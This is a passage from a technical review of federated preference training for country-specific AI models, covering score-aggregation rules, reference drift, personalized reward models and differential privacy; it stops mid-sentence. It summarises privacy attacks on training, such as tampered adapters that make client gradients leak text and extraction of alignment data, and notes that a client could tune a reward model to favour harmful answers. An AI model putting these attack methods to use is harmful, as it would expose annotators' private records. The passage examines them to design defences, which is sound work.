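Clients with the same preferences can still have different data. *FedPDPO* (Zhu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) used a synthetic dataset of about 4,700 pairs of secure and insecure code. With 11 clients, models trained with DPO picked the preferred code 87.2% of the time when the clients' data was alike, but only 80.3% when it differed systematically.

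Every client preferred the secure code, so the loss came from differences in the kind of data, not from conflicting values. Countries that agree models should refuse to help with scams could have the same problem if their scams and languages differ.

Zhu and colleagues propose FedPDPO, which shares a LoRA adapter but keeps other parts of the model private, including the output layer and a small reward model. When 11 clients each held code in a different programming language, FedPDPO scored 92.8%, compared with 84.1% for plain federated DPO. In a harder test, where three clients held data on web-based question answering, Python code and general instructions, the scores were 73.4% and 68.3%.

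These gains may owe little to federation. On DistilGPT-2, each client trained about 39 million private parameters and only 0.3 million shared ones. Zhu and colleagues compared FedPDPO with other federated methods, but not with clients training alone or with training on pooled data. They also measured only whether a model gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. A model can pass that test and still comply with a harmful request, because it may write an answer that is neither of the two.

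*Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters* (Jiang and Sarkar, 2026) reverses the arrangement. Clients share the whole base model, and each keeps a private adapter for its own preferences. This resembles a shared core with national adapters, but it loses the advantage of low traffic because every client has to upload a change as large as the model itself. For a 7-billion-parameter model, that would be about 28 gigabytes per round.

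In Jiang and Sarkar's main experiment, five clients each held 120 pairs. After training, the clients' models ranked between 75% and 85% of their own training pairs correctly, and the model trained on the pooled data ranked about 75% correctly. Jiang and Sarkar explain that the pooled model did badly because it processed only four records per step, whereas the five clients together processed 20. Their pooled run therefore doesn't show the best that pooling could achieve. They also don't report refusals.

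### Did reference drift stop training?

Jiang, Liu and Sarkar argue that federated DPO can also suffer from what they call reference drift, a failure that cannot occur in ordinary federated training. If clients use different reference models, they optimize different rewards even when their current models are identical. The proposed remedy is for the server to regularly send all clients the current shared model as their new reference.

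The experiment used a 16-million-parameter model with no pretrained weights, which would have been almost incapable of writing a sensible answer. Five clients held 120 preference pairs between them. Three had mostly conversations with an assistant, and two had mostly Reddit posts. Some runs used a server. In others, the clients formed a ring, and each averaged its model with those of its two neighbours.

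| Training | Reference model | Loss after 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | One for all the data | 0.42 |
| Ring, no resets | Each client's own, frozen at the start | 0.55 |
| Server, with resets | The current shared model, adopted every four rounds | 0.62 |
| Server, no resets | Not synchronized | 0.68–0.70 |
| Ring, with resets | The average of neighbours' models, adopted every four rounds | 0.68–0.70 |

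Jiang, Liu and Sarkar conclude that reference drift stalled the server run that had no resets, and that adding resets fixed the problem. But they don't explain how the clients in that run came to have different reference models. In ordinary federated DPO, every client starts with the same model and freezes a copy as its reference, so the references stay identical without synchronization.

The ring runs fit the theory badly. Jiang, Liu and Sarkar intended the version without resets to expose reference drift, yet it had the lowest loss of the four distributed runs. Either its clients started from the same weights, so their frozen references were identical and there was no drift, or they started from different weights and drift did little harm. The ring clients that adopted different references, by copying their neighbours' averages, were among those that stalled. Some of the no-reset version's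 advantage may also come from each client keeping a partly independent model, which could fit its own data better than a shared one.

Other experiments show that federated DPO can make progress without resetting the reference model. Jiang's five clients used one frozen copy of DistilGPT-2 as their reference, and their loss fell steadily over 80 rounds. Ye and colleagues also kept the reference fixed, and their models refused more often after training.

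Jiang, Liu and Sarkar support their account with a thought experiment. Two clients have opposite preferences about the same pair of answers, and each client's reference model slightly favours the answer its annotators prefer. The two gradients nearly cancel, so the shared model doesn't move. The same thing would happen with a shared reference, although the researchers say it wouldn't. The slopes at the start of training would be −0.5 and +0.5, which cancel exactly. The even split between the annotators causes this, so pooled training would make no progress either.

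Another problem would arise if clients used different reference models, for example because each country insisted on its own sovereign model. Each client would pull the shared model towards a target that depended partly on its own reference, so the result would differ from that of pooled training. Training could still reduce the combined loss, which remains a fixed function of the shared model's weights as long as the references stay frozen.

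The final losses in the table are also hard to compare. At every reset, the model and its new reference become identical, so all gains return to zero and the loss returns to $\log 2 = 0.693$, however much the model has learned. The 0.62 for the server run with resets therefore reflects progress since the last reset, while the 0.42 for pooled training reflects progress over the whole run. The apparent stall might not even be real. If the clients without synchronization took each new shared model as their reference, their loss would stay near 0.69 while the model kept improving. Jiang, Liu and Sarkar don't say whether the clients did this.

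The win rate is a fairer measure because it compares every model with the original reference. It is the share of 60 held-out pairs on which training shifted the model towards the preferred answer. The pooled model scored about 67%, and all the distributed models scored lower. With only 60 pairs, though, each score has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

Resetting the reference model also amplifies the majority's preference. In the example with 900 records against 100, training moves the predicted preference for refusal to odds of 9 to 1. After a reset, training on the same records multiplies the odds by nine again, so measured against the original reference they are 81 to 1, or 98.8%. After another reset and a third period of training, they are 729 to 1. Each reset lets the model move further from the original, which may have had safety training worth keeping.

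Countries can avoid these problems by agreeing on one reference model before the first round and keeping it frozen. They can confirm that everyone has the same copy by comparing file checksums, which reveal nothing about anyone's records.

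## Sharing scores: an experiment with countries as clients

Countries can also shape a shared model without training it themselves. A central developer has the model write answers, each country scores them, and the developer trains the model on the combined scores. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) tested this in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*. They treated each country as a client and used data from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys. For 2,554 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as politics and religion, the data give the share of people in each country who chose each option. The model, Google's Gemma 2 2B, had to predict those shares or rank the options by popularity.

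### How a country scores an answer

One question is whether Germany has too much influence in the EU, too little or about the right amount, with a fourth option for don't know or no answer. Gemma might answer 0.65, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05. The server sends the question and this answer to every country. There, a small model called a preference predictor estimates how local people would reply, and the country returns a score for how closely the answer matches the estimate. The server combines the scores into one reward and updates Gemma by reinforcement learning.

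The question in the prompt is what "a typical group" would choose, with no country named, so the same answer has to apply to every country. If 70% of people in one country pick an option and 30% in another do, no single answer can match both.

Srewa and colleagues also used the predictors' estimates, rather than the survey replies, to measure success, so a predictor that was inaccurate for its country would distort both the training and the test.

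### The predictors' weights still travel

Only scores leave a country while Gemma is training, but the predictor's weights leave earlier. *PluralLLM* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) describes training the predictor by federated averaging, in which every participating group sent its weights to the server in each of 1,300 rounds. A country whose rules cover model updates would have to clear these updates too, though the predictor is far smaller than a language model and needs training only once.

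All countries end up with the same predictor. Before each question, a country gives it a few examples of its own replies, and the predictor bases its estimate on them. These examples stay in the country. A country that joins late can therefore use the finished predictor without sending any weights. Srewa and colleagues tested this by leaving 40% of the groups out of training. On those groups, the federated predictor scored about 4% higher than one trained on pooled data.

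They also report that federated training converged 46% faster, in 634 rounds compared with 1,180 passes for pooled training. But each federated round included six local passes, for a total of about 3,800. The extra training may also explain some of the 4%.

### Rules for combining the scores

Suppose three countries give an answer scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1.

| Rule | Combined score | Who counts |
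|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.6 | Every country equally |
| Minimum | 0.1 | Only the least satisfied country |
| Maximum | 0.9 | Only the most satisfied country |
| Alpha, set to −5 | 0.31 | Every country, but low scores count for more |

The average gives each country the same weight, whereas federated averaging gives small countries less influence because they have fewer records.

The alpha rule, which Srewa and colleagues take from earlier work by Park and colleagues, covers the other three as special cases. For scores $r_1, \dots, r_N$ it is

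$$\text{Agg}_\alpha(r) = \frac{1}{\alpha} \log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\alpha r_i}\right)$$

With $\alpha = -5$, the three exponentials are 0.011, 0.018 and 0.607. Their mean is 0.212, its logarithm is −1.55, and dividing by −5 gives 0.31. The result approaches the average as $\alpha$ approaches zero, the minimum as $\alpha$ becomes very negative, and the maximum as $\alpha$ becomes very large.

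Srewa and colleagues propose an adaptive version in which each country $g$ has its own weight $\alpha_g$. The weight depends on $h_g$, a record of how well the model has matched that country so far:

$$\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{g} e^{\alpha_g r_g}\right), \qquad \alpha_g = \frac{e^{(1-h_g)/0.1}}{\sum_{k} e^{(1-h_k)/0.1}}$$

A country whose record is 0.1 lower than another's gets 2.7 times the weight. The server uses this formula only when the countries' scores are uneven, meaning that a fairness index, averaged over all the questions in a batch, is below 0.9. Otherwise, it takes the plain average. For one question, the index is $1/(1 + \sigma^2/\mu^2)$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the countries' scores.

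Scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 have an index of 0.74, so the adaptive weights would apply. Scores of 0.8, 0.65 and 0.35 have an index of 0.91 and would count as even, although the lowest is less than half the highest.

### Results for the average and worst-served country

The table gives results for two of the experiments. In the first, the model predicted shares, and the figures are Wasserstein distances, which measure how far the predicted shares are from the target (lower is better). In the second, it ranked the options, and the figures are Borda scores, which give most credit for getting the top places right (higher is better).

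| Rule | Distance, average country | Distance, worst-served | Ranking, average country | Ranking, worst-served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Minimum | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Maximum | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Adaptive | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.45 |

Before reinforcement learning, the average distance was 0.10 and the average ranking score was 0.50, so training on countries' scores helped under every rule. In the first experiment, the maximum rule gave the best average and the worst result for the worst-served country, as expected. In the second, the worst-served country did better under plain averaging than under the minimum rule, which is meant to protect it.

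The differences between rules may be partly noise, since the results have no error ranges. In another ranking experiment, which used a different measure as the reward, the maximum rule gave the best Borda scores for both the average country (0.53) and the worst-served one (0.44). The second result is unexpected, because the maximum rule ignores poorly served countries.

### Does the adaptive rule help?

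Srewa and colleagues conclude that their adaptive rule consistently achieves superior fairness, and they recommend it with Wasserstein distance or cosine similarity as the reward for predicting shares. But the starting model's fairness index was already 0.98 on the first measure and 0.97 on the second. Both are above the 0.9 cutoff, so the server probably never used the adaptive weights and just took an average.

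The results fit this explanation. With Wasserstein rewards, the adaptive rule and the plain average both had a fairness index of 0.99, and they matched each other on distance for both the average country and the worst-served one. With cosine rewards, they also tied on several measures.

The two rules produced different models when the fairness index started below 0.9, but the evidence for the adaptive rule in those cases is mixed. In the ranking experiment in the table, the adaptive rule gave the best average score and raised the fairness index to 0.95, compared with 0.92 for plain averaging, but it did slightly worse for the worst-served country. The paper's discussion gives 0.61 as the adaptive rule's score for that country, but 0.61 is its average score. When the reward was KL divergence, another measure of the gap between predicted and target shares, the worst-served country's rank correlation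 was 0.18 under the adaptive rule and 0.29 under plain averaging.

The researchers have since raised the cutoff to 0.99, explaining in *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) that a lower value would bring back plain averaging too early. They tested three small models on the country data. Each cell below gives the similarity score for the average country, then for the worst-served one.

| Model | Average rule | Minimum rule | Adaptive rule, new cutoff |
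|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.839, 0.812 | 0.834, 0.808 | 0.861, 0.843 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.826, 0.802 | 0.826, 0.801 | 0.848, 0.834 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.726, 0.706 | 0.810, 0.786 | 0.824, 0.809 |

This is better evidence for the adaptive rule, which came first for both the average and the worst-served country in all three models. The gains for Gemma and Llama are small, though. The advertised improvement of up to 28% for the worst-served group comes from Gemma's ranking task, where the score was 0.434 before training, 0.359 with averaging and 0.461 with the adaptive rule.

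The fairness index in these results is harder to interpret. For Gemma, it is exactly 0.0300 lower under averaging than under the minimum rule on all three similarity measures, even though the gap between the average and the worst-served country is almost the same under both rules. The scores themselves are a safer basis for comparison.

An outside test was much less favourable. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Replacing Parameters with Preferences*, trained a model to answer questions about images, using three clients with different kinds of question. Their version of the adaptive rule reached 48.2% accuracy, compared with 61.1% for averaging the clients' scores and 62.4% for the model before training. In a second test, where the training questions differed from every client's data, the rule did better and slightly beat the method Lu and colleagues proposed. The clients differed in expertise,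 not in values, so these results are weak evidence of how the rule would settle a disagreement between countries.

### Survey opinions are not refusals

None of the experiments with countries measured attack success, refusals or over-refusal. Learning to predict what people in Nigeria think about Germany's influence doesn't teach a model to refuse requests. Srewa and colleagues acknowledge that the Pew data may be relatively easy to reconcile across groups and suggest testing on more conflicting preferences.

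Their later results support that concern. Before any training, Gemma's similarity score on the country data was 0.783 for the average country and 0.773 for the worst-served country, a gap of 0.01. The gap on the same measure was about 0.1 for a survey that divided Americans by religion, income, party and other traits. There was therefore little unfairness between countries for any rule to fix. Countries that disagree about abortion pills or insults to a king would be a harder test.

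Adapting the method to safety would be fairly simple. The server would send out risky prompts with several candidate answers, including refusals, and each country would score them with a reward model trained on its own judgments of harm. Each country's records would stay within its borders. But the countries would only score what the server sent them. If nobody outside South Korea thought to write a prompt about *jeonse* fraud, the South Korean reward model would never be used to mark down an answer that helped with it.

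### Averages for opinions, vetoes for severe harm

Averaging makes sense for matters of opinion because a compromise is usually acceptable. A country that prefers slightly longer or more formal answers loses little if it doesn't get them. Severe harm is different, because one country's strong objection may be correct and the others may have missed the problem.

Suppose ten countries' reward models score an answer that explains how to cheat tenants out of their deposits. Nine don't detect the scam and give it 0.9, while the tenth gives it 0. All ten give a refusal 0.7. The harmful answer averages 0.81, so training would favour it over the refusal. Under the minimum rule, the harmful answer would get 0 and training would favour the refusal.

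But a flyer criticizing a head of state could get the same scores, with nine countries approving and one government's reward model giving it 0. A formula that uses only the ten scores cannot distinguish the two cases. Applying the minimum rule to everything would give each government a veto over what the model says in every country.

A safer design would have countries return two scores for each answer, one for overall quality and one for a short list of harms they had agreed on in advance, such as helping to make a nerve agent. The server would average the quality scores. If any country's harm score passed a set limit, the answer would get a large penalty whatever its average quality score. Countries would leave disputed subjects off the list and could handle them with local adapters or rules. Someone would still have to check that a country wasn't reporting political criticism as a listed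 harm.

The alpha rule is a poor substitute for a veto because one country's objection counts for less as more countries join. With $\alpha = -5$, an answer that scores 0 in one country and 1 in two others gets a combined score of 0.22. With 49 others instead of two, the combined score is 0.73.

The adaptive rule has a different weakness, which is that it gives more weight to countries the model has served badly in the past, and these may not be the ones objecting now. Suppose three countries have past records of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. The third then holds more than 99% of the weight. If the first country finds an answer harmful and scores it 0.1 instead of its usual 0.9, the combined reward changes by less than 0.0001.

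Minimums and vetoes also need scores that mean the same thing in every country, which separately trained reward models don't guarantee. If one country's scores were all 0.5 too low, averaging would still rank the answers correctly, since every answer would lose the same amount. Under the minimum rule, however, that country's scores would determine almost every result. The Pew experiments avoided this problem because every country measured similarity on the same scale.

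Lu and colleagues had each client subtract its mean score and divide by its standard deviation. Without this step, accuracy under their method fell from 70.1% to 54.2%. But a single correction per country can't remove offsets that vary between prompts, so countries would probably also need to score a shared set of reference answers to agree on where the limit lies.

### Reward models that differ between clients

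Countries that can have different models do not need a single combined reward. Several methods from 2026 let clients learn from each other while keeping some of their differences.

In the method that Lu and colleagues propose, each client trains a reward model alone and never shares it. A small network called a router selects which client's reward model scores each answer. The clients train the router together, so they do share its weights. On eight kinds of question that no client had trained on, the resulting model answered 66.4% correctly, compared with 60.5% when the server averaged all the clients' scores.

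The returned scores also revealed little about individual records. Lu and colleagues tried to use them to determine whether a given comparison had been in a client's training data, and did no better than chance. The router has a serious drawback for safety, though, because it sends each answer to only one client, so the country that would have objected may never see it.

In *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*, Koo, Kim and colleagues (2026) train one reward model that adjusts to each client. The model uses a client's own comparisons to infer a short list of numbers summarizing that client's preferences, and it scores answers accordingly. The server then trains a language model that takes the same summary as an input. In the main test, half of the clients had only comparisons about helpfulness and the other half only comparisons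 about harmlessness.

The table gives results for ten clients that took part in training and ten new ones, whose summaries the method inferred without further training. Each figure is the share of answers that GPT-4o preferred to the original model's.

| Method | Helpfulness, trained clients | Helpfulness, new clients | Harmlessness, trained clients | Harmlessness, new clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
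| Federated DPO, one model for all | 46.4% | 47.3% | 78.6% | 79.2% |
| Simpler personalized method | 56.2% | 49.3% | 83.8% | 75.2% |
| Koo and colleagues' method | 65.3% | 63.2% | 94.3% | 91.2% |

The method also worked well when only a minority of clients had harmlessness data. With two such clients in ten, it won 87.2% of the harmlessness comparisons, compared with 89.2% when the groups were equal. The win rate of FedBiscuit, an older method that builds one shared model, fell from 75.1% to 70.2%.

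This kind of personalization reduces privacy. Each client sends its summary to the server, which passes it on to other clients. The summary is only 256 bytes, but it is designed to separate clients by their preferences, so it reveals which side of a disputed question a client is on. That may be harmless when the client is a whole country but sensitive when it is a clinic with four annotators.

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity*, take a simpler approach. Clients train one shared reward model by federated averaging, and each then fine-tunes its own copy on local data. They simulated 40 clients in four groups with conflicting preferences, such as for simple or PhD-level explanations. With equal-sized groups, the shared model agreed with clients' choices only 50.4% of the time, no better than guessing. After ten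 local training steps, agreement rose to 93.5%, higher than the 91.5% for models trained separately for each group.

Kim and colleagues explain that all the clients had taught the model to tell the two styles apart, but their opposite preferences had cancelled out. Each client then only had to teach its copy which style to prefer. Countries that disagree may therefore still gain from training together, provided each can finish training its own copy within its borders.

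This worked less well when the groups were unequal, with 15 clients in each of two groups and five in each of the others. After 200 rounds, the shared model favoured the majority so strongly that ten local steps made no difference, and accuracy stayed at about 62%. Choosing clients evenly from all four groups in each round raised it to 92.4%. Plain averaging reached 90.6% after 400 rounds, so the imbalance slowed learning but didn't prevent it. A federated project could get the same protection by giving each country an equal share of every round, however many records the country holds.

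The benefit was much smaller with real people. On summaries of Reddit posts judged by 34 annotators, accuracy after local training was 64.4% with balanced sampling, 63.0% with plain averaging and 54.6% when each annotator's model trained alone. Sharing clearly helped, but the 1.4-point gain from balancing came from a single training run and could easily be noise.

Neither of these methods for personalizing a reward model separates the preferences clients may change from the refusals they shouldn't. Koo and colleagues treat harmlessness as something only some clients want, and they call for safety guardrails in any real deployment. In Kim and colleagues' method, a client can reverse a preference in ten steps, and nothing stops it from making its reward model favor explaining nerve agents over refusing to. The agreed harms would need a separate reward model that no country could adjust alone.

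## Adding noise to protect preferences: what privacy costs

The model updates or scores that countries share depend on their annotators' records, so a recipient may be able to infer those records. Adding random noise makes this harder, but it also makes it harder for the model to learn the annotators' preferences.

### What updates and finished models reveal

In a gradient inversion attack, someone who sees a client's update reconstructs the text that produced it. Early attacks on language models worked only for short passages or for updates that combined few examples. *SOMP* (2026) presents an attack designed to extract several texts from one combined update, so averaging over many records may protect them less than it used to. *TIGER* (2026) points out that existing attacks can fail for technical reasons, which makes the risk look smaller than it is, so a failed attack doesn't prove that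 an update is safe.

*MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) describes an attack in which a malicious server sends clients a tampered language model and a tampered LoRA adapter, built so that the gradients the clients return contain their training text. Clients could detect the tampered model by comparing its checksum with that of the public release, but the adapter is harder to check because it changes every round.

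Finished models also leak training data. According to *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025), open models readily reproduce data from the later stages of their training, including data used to make them safer. A search for near-identical strings would have found at most about a tenth of the reproduced data.

Even if nobody can extract a record, an attacker who already has it may be able to tell whether a developer trained on it, which is called membership inference. In *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2024) designed a version for preference data that compares the probabilities the finished model and a reference model give to the same answers. They found that models trained with DPO are more vulnerable than those trained with reinforcement learning, because DPO trains the released model directly on the records.

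In *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization*, Yang, Liu and Li (2026) adapted this attack to a two-billion-parameter model that had been trained for only 100 steps of DPO. Given one record from the training data and one from outside it, the attack correctly identified the training record about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### What differential privacy promises

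Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the result of training. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, use the standard definition. A randomized training method $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $S$ of possible results,

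$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

The number $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure, often one in 100,000. If $\delta$ is zero, seeing the finished model can multiply an observer's odds about a user's preference by at most $e^\varepsilon$. Suppose an observer thinks User 417 was equally likely to prefer the answer explaining how to get abortion pills or the one declining. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, seeing the model could make the observer at most 62% sure of her choice, and at $\varepsilon = 1$ at most 73% sure. At $\varepsilon = 16$, the odds could grow almost nine-million-fold, so the guarantee rules out very little.

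Later computations on a private result cannot weaken the privacy guarantee unless they use the original records again. But each new use of the records adds to the privacy loss. By simple addition, ten releases at $\varepsilon = 1$ have a total $\varepsilon$ of 10, although more careful accounting often gives a smaller total.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as "one record" in the definition.

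| What the guarantee covers | What it hides | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| One label | Which answer User 417 preferred | Her question and both answers get no protection |
| One record | Whether the data included her question about abortion pills | Her other records may give her away |
| One person | Whether she took part at all | It needs more noise |
| One country's dataset | What the country's annotators prefer | The model can learn very little from that country |

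Adding enough noise to protect a whole country's dataset would defeat the purpose of cooperation, because the model would have to turn out almost the same even if all that country's annotators had made the opposite choices. A project with ten countries also has only ten contributions to mix, whereas a phone company can hide each phone's contribution among millions.

### Flipping labels at random

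The simplest way to protect a label is randomized response, which pollsters have long used for embarrassing questions. A computer keeps each label with probability $e^\varepsilon/(e^\varepsilon + 1)$ and otherwise flips it. At $\varepsilon = 1$ it flips about 27% of labels, so no single label is reliable evidence of what the annotator chose.

Flipping also makes majorities look smaller. If 60% of annotators prefer answer A, only 54.6% of labels will favour it after flipping. The majority's margin over an even split shrinks from 10 points to 4.6, or 46% of its original size. A developer who knows the flip rate can scale the result back up, but this also scales up the random error. When opinion is close to evenly split, the developer needs $1/0.462^2 \approx 4.7$ times as many labels for the same precision.

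| $\varepsilon$ | Labels flipped | Signal left | Labels needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 24% | 16.7 times as many |
| 1 | 27% | 46% | 4.7 times as many |
| 2 | 12% | 76% | 1.7 times as many |
| 4 | 2% | 96% | 1.1 times as many |

Where annotators mostly agree, measuring the exact level of agreement takes even more labels. If 90% prefer a refusal, the developer needs about 11 times as many labels at $\varepsilon = 1$ as it would without flipping, because unflipped labels would vary little and the flips add most of the randomness. However, a few dozen noisy labels would usually be enough to tell which answer the majority prefers.

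The privacy guarantee behind these figures covers one label at a time. Researchers collected judgments from 3,603 people in five countries, who made about 65 comparisons each. If ten of one person's comparisons concerned abortion and she favored the same side in all ten, random flipping at $\varepsilon = 1$ would typically leave about seven of her labels unchanged. An observer who started out 50% sure of her view could then multiply the odds by $e^{7-3} \approx 55$ and become 98% sure. To protect the person instead of the label, a developer would have to divide $\varepsilon$ among all of that person's comparisons or use fewer of them.

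DPO also underestimates preferences when labels have been flipped, unless someone corrects for the flipping. In the earlier example with 900 records against 100, flipping at $\varepsilon = 1$ would lower the predicted preference for refusing from 90% to 68%. More data wouldn't fix this, because flipping weakens the preference in the labels.

### Adding noise to gradients

Noisy gradient training, usually called DP-SGD, can protect the whole record. At each step, the developer computes a separate gradient $g_i$ for each of the $m$ records in the batch. Any gradient longer than a limit $C$ is shortened, or clipped, to length $C$, so that no record can have an unlimited effect. The developer then adds Gaussian noise $\xi$ and averages:

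$$\tilde{g} = \frac{1}{m}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} g_i \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right) + \xi\right), \qquad \xi \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)$$

Larger batches reduce the noise in the average gradient. If two countries each use all their records at every step and want the same protection, a country with 1,000 records has nine times as much noise in its average gradient as one with 9,000. Privacy protection therefore degrades the gradients of countries with fewer records more, and these countries also have less influence on the shared model.

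Jiang, Xiao and colleagues tried this method with DPO on a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, using Anthropic's HH dataset. Even at the weak privacy setting of $\varepsilon = 16$, the model learned very little. Its loss fell from 0.693 to 0.688, and it ranked 55% of test pairs correctly. Without noise, the loss fell to 0.62 and the model ranked 64% correctly. Training also took six times as long with noise, because the method computes a separate gradient for every record.

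### PrivDPO: noise in one direction

Noisy gradient training adds noise to every adjustable weight, but a preference label affects the DPO gradient in only one direction. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues' method, PrivDPO, takes advantage of this. Suppose the two answers are A and B, and define

$$v = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(A \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(B \mid x)$$

The vector $v$ is the direction that makes A more likely relative to B, and it depends only on the text. Let $\psi$ be the model's current probability that B is the preferred answer. A DPO step moves the weights in proportion to $\beta\psi v$ if the annotator chose A and $\beta(\psi - 1)v$ if she chose B, so her choice affects only the coefficient of $v$.

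PrivDPO replaces that number with a random one. If she chose A, it uses

$$\tilde{\psi} = \begin{cases} \psi + \dfrac{1}{e^\varepsilon - 1} & \text{with probability } \dfrac{e^\varepsilon}{e^\varepsilon + 1} \\[2ex] \psi - 1 - \dfrac{1}{e^\varepsilon - 1} & \text{with probability } \dfrac{1}{e^\varepsilon + 1} \end{cases}$$

Before training, $\psi = 0.5$. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the random number $\tilde{\psi}$ is +1.08 with probability 73% and −1.08 with probability 27%, which averages out to the correct 0.5. If the annotator had chosen B, these probabilities would be reversed, so an observer who saw +1.08 couldn't be sure which answer she preferred. The developer multiplies each record's loss by $\tilde{\psi}/\psi$, which takes almost no extra time and doesn't require separate gradients.

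Jiang, Xiao and colleagues present this as different from flipping labels, but the two are closely related. Suppose a computer flips each label with probability $q = 1/(e^\varepsilon + 1)$, and the developer then trains with the corrected loss

$$\tilde{\ell} = \frac{(1-q)\,\ell_{\text{as labelled}} - q\,\ell_{\text{reversed}}}{1 - 2q}$$

where $\ell_{\text{as labelled}}$ is the DPO loss for the label after flipping and $\ell_{\text{reversed}}$ is the loss for the opposite label. The gradients are exactly those of PrivDPO. Its advantage over ordinary randomized response therefore comes from correcting the bias, not from a better kind of noise.

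This is useful for localization because a country could flip its labels once at home and let anyone train with the corrected loss. The developer could also reuse the flipped labels repeatedly without weakening the guarantee. PrivDPO, by contrast, draws new random numbers each time it uses a record, so its total $\varepsilon$ rises with each pass through the data, and the researchers made only one pass.

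The table shows the percentage of HH test pairs that each model ranked correctly. A ranking counts as correct if training shifted the model towards the preferred answer. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Flipped labels, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | PrivDPO, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | Flipped labels, $\varepsilon = 1$ | PrivDPO, $\varepsilon = 1$ | DPO without noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 54.6% | 56.9% | 58.8% | 59.8% | 62.5% |
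| Qwen2.5 3B | 58.6% | 59.4% | 60.3% | 63.6% | 64.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.0% | 61.1% | 62.7% | 64.9% | 66.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.9% | 63.2% | Not tested | Not tested | Not given |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 59.1% | 65.6% | Not tested | Not tested | Not given |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 55.5% | 65.2% | Not tested | Not tested | Not given |

At $\varepsilon = 1$, PrivDPO came within 1 to 3 percentage points of ordinary DPO on the small models. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the gap was 5 to 6 points, and GPT-4.1, acting as judge, preferred PrivDPO's answers to ordinary DPO's 40% to 49% of the time. The researchers conclude that private training works for models of up to 32 billion parameters "without notable compromises". PrivDPO clearly beat uncorrected flipping at that size, but without a score for ordinary DPO it's impossible to say how much performance the larger models lost.

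In a simple test of the protection, an attacker tried to guess annotators' choices from the finished model. After ordinary DPO, the attacker gained 7 to 10 percentage points on the training records beyond what general knowledge of people's preferences would explain. After PrivDPO at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the gain was below one point on all three datasets.

### When the prompt is the secret

PrivDPO assumes that the prompt and both answers are not secret. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that protecting the preference alone is not enough when the text is sensitive. Red-team data often violates this assumption. If a record contains a new attack, working instructions for a nerve agent, and a refusal, the text itself is dangerous, and almost anyone would guess that the annotator preferred the refusal. Randomizing the label would therefore add noise to safety training and protect almost nothing.

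Before applying PrivDPO, developers often train the model on the preferred answers, but this would reveal the annotators' choices. The researchers avoid this by training equally on the preferred and rejected answers. That is reasonable when both answers are summaries of a Reddit post, but with red-team data it could teach the model to write the harmful answer. For such records, a developer would do better to skip this stage or use public examples of safe answers instead.

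Cho and Sun protect the whole record. Their example is a prompt from a 35-year-old software engineer in the San Francisco area with early-onset Parkinson's disease, which could identify the person without giving a name. In their method, the developer freezes a public language model and adds noise to the gradients only when training a small reward model, which takes the frozen model's internal state as input. When a user sends a prompt, the public model generates several candidate answers and the reward model picks one.

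Training a small reward model and using it to pick among answers avoids much of the damage from clipping. When a model trains directly with DPO, a single record's gradient has no upper limit, so clipping may distort many gradients. The small reward model's gradients have a known maximum, so the developer can set the clipping threshold $C$ at that level. Picking among answers doesn't use the records again, so it causes no further privacy loss.

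Cho and Sun trained on 32,000 HH pairs with Gemma 2B. Their reward model ranked 58.9% of test pairs correctly at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and 59.7% at $\varepsilon = 2$. Private DPO with a LoRA adapter scored about 52% at every setting, and a method that privately trained both a reward model and the language model scored about 53%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the reward model was built to rank answers, while the other two methods were scored on how probable each answer is under a language model. A language model's answers can improve without its probabilities ranking the pairs much more accurately.

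Their simulations compare the resulting behaviour more directly. With 1,000 records, $\varepsilon = 1$ and a strong penalty for moving away from the reference model, private DPO left the model 4.8 times as far from the best achievable result as it was before training. Cho and Sun's method closed more than half of the original gap. With a weaker penalty, the two methods did about equally well at that sample size.

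The reward model can only pick from the answers the public model writes, and a small set may not include a good one. In one example, a user asked for a chief executive's phone number. With 2 or 4 candidates, the selected answer contained an invented number, but with 8, 16 or 32 it was a refusal. If the public model never refuses requests for help with *jeonse* fraud, the reward model has no refusal to pick. Writing many candidates also takes more computation for every answer.

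### Whether the stated epsilon covers all of training

A value of $\varepsilon$ means little unless it covers every use of the records. Jiang, Liu and Sarkar tested noise in federated DPO with the same 16-million-parameter model and five simulated clients as in their test of reference drift. They clipped the clients' gradients to length 1 and set the noise with the formula

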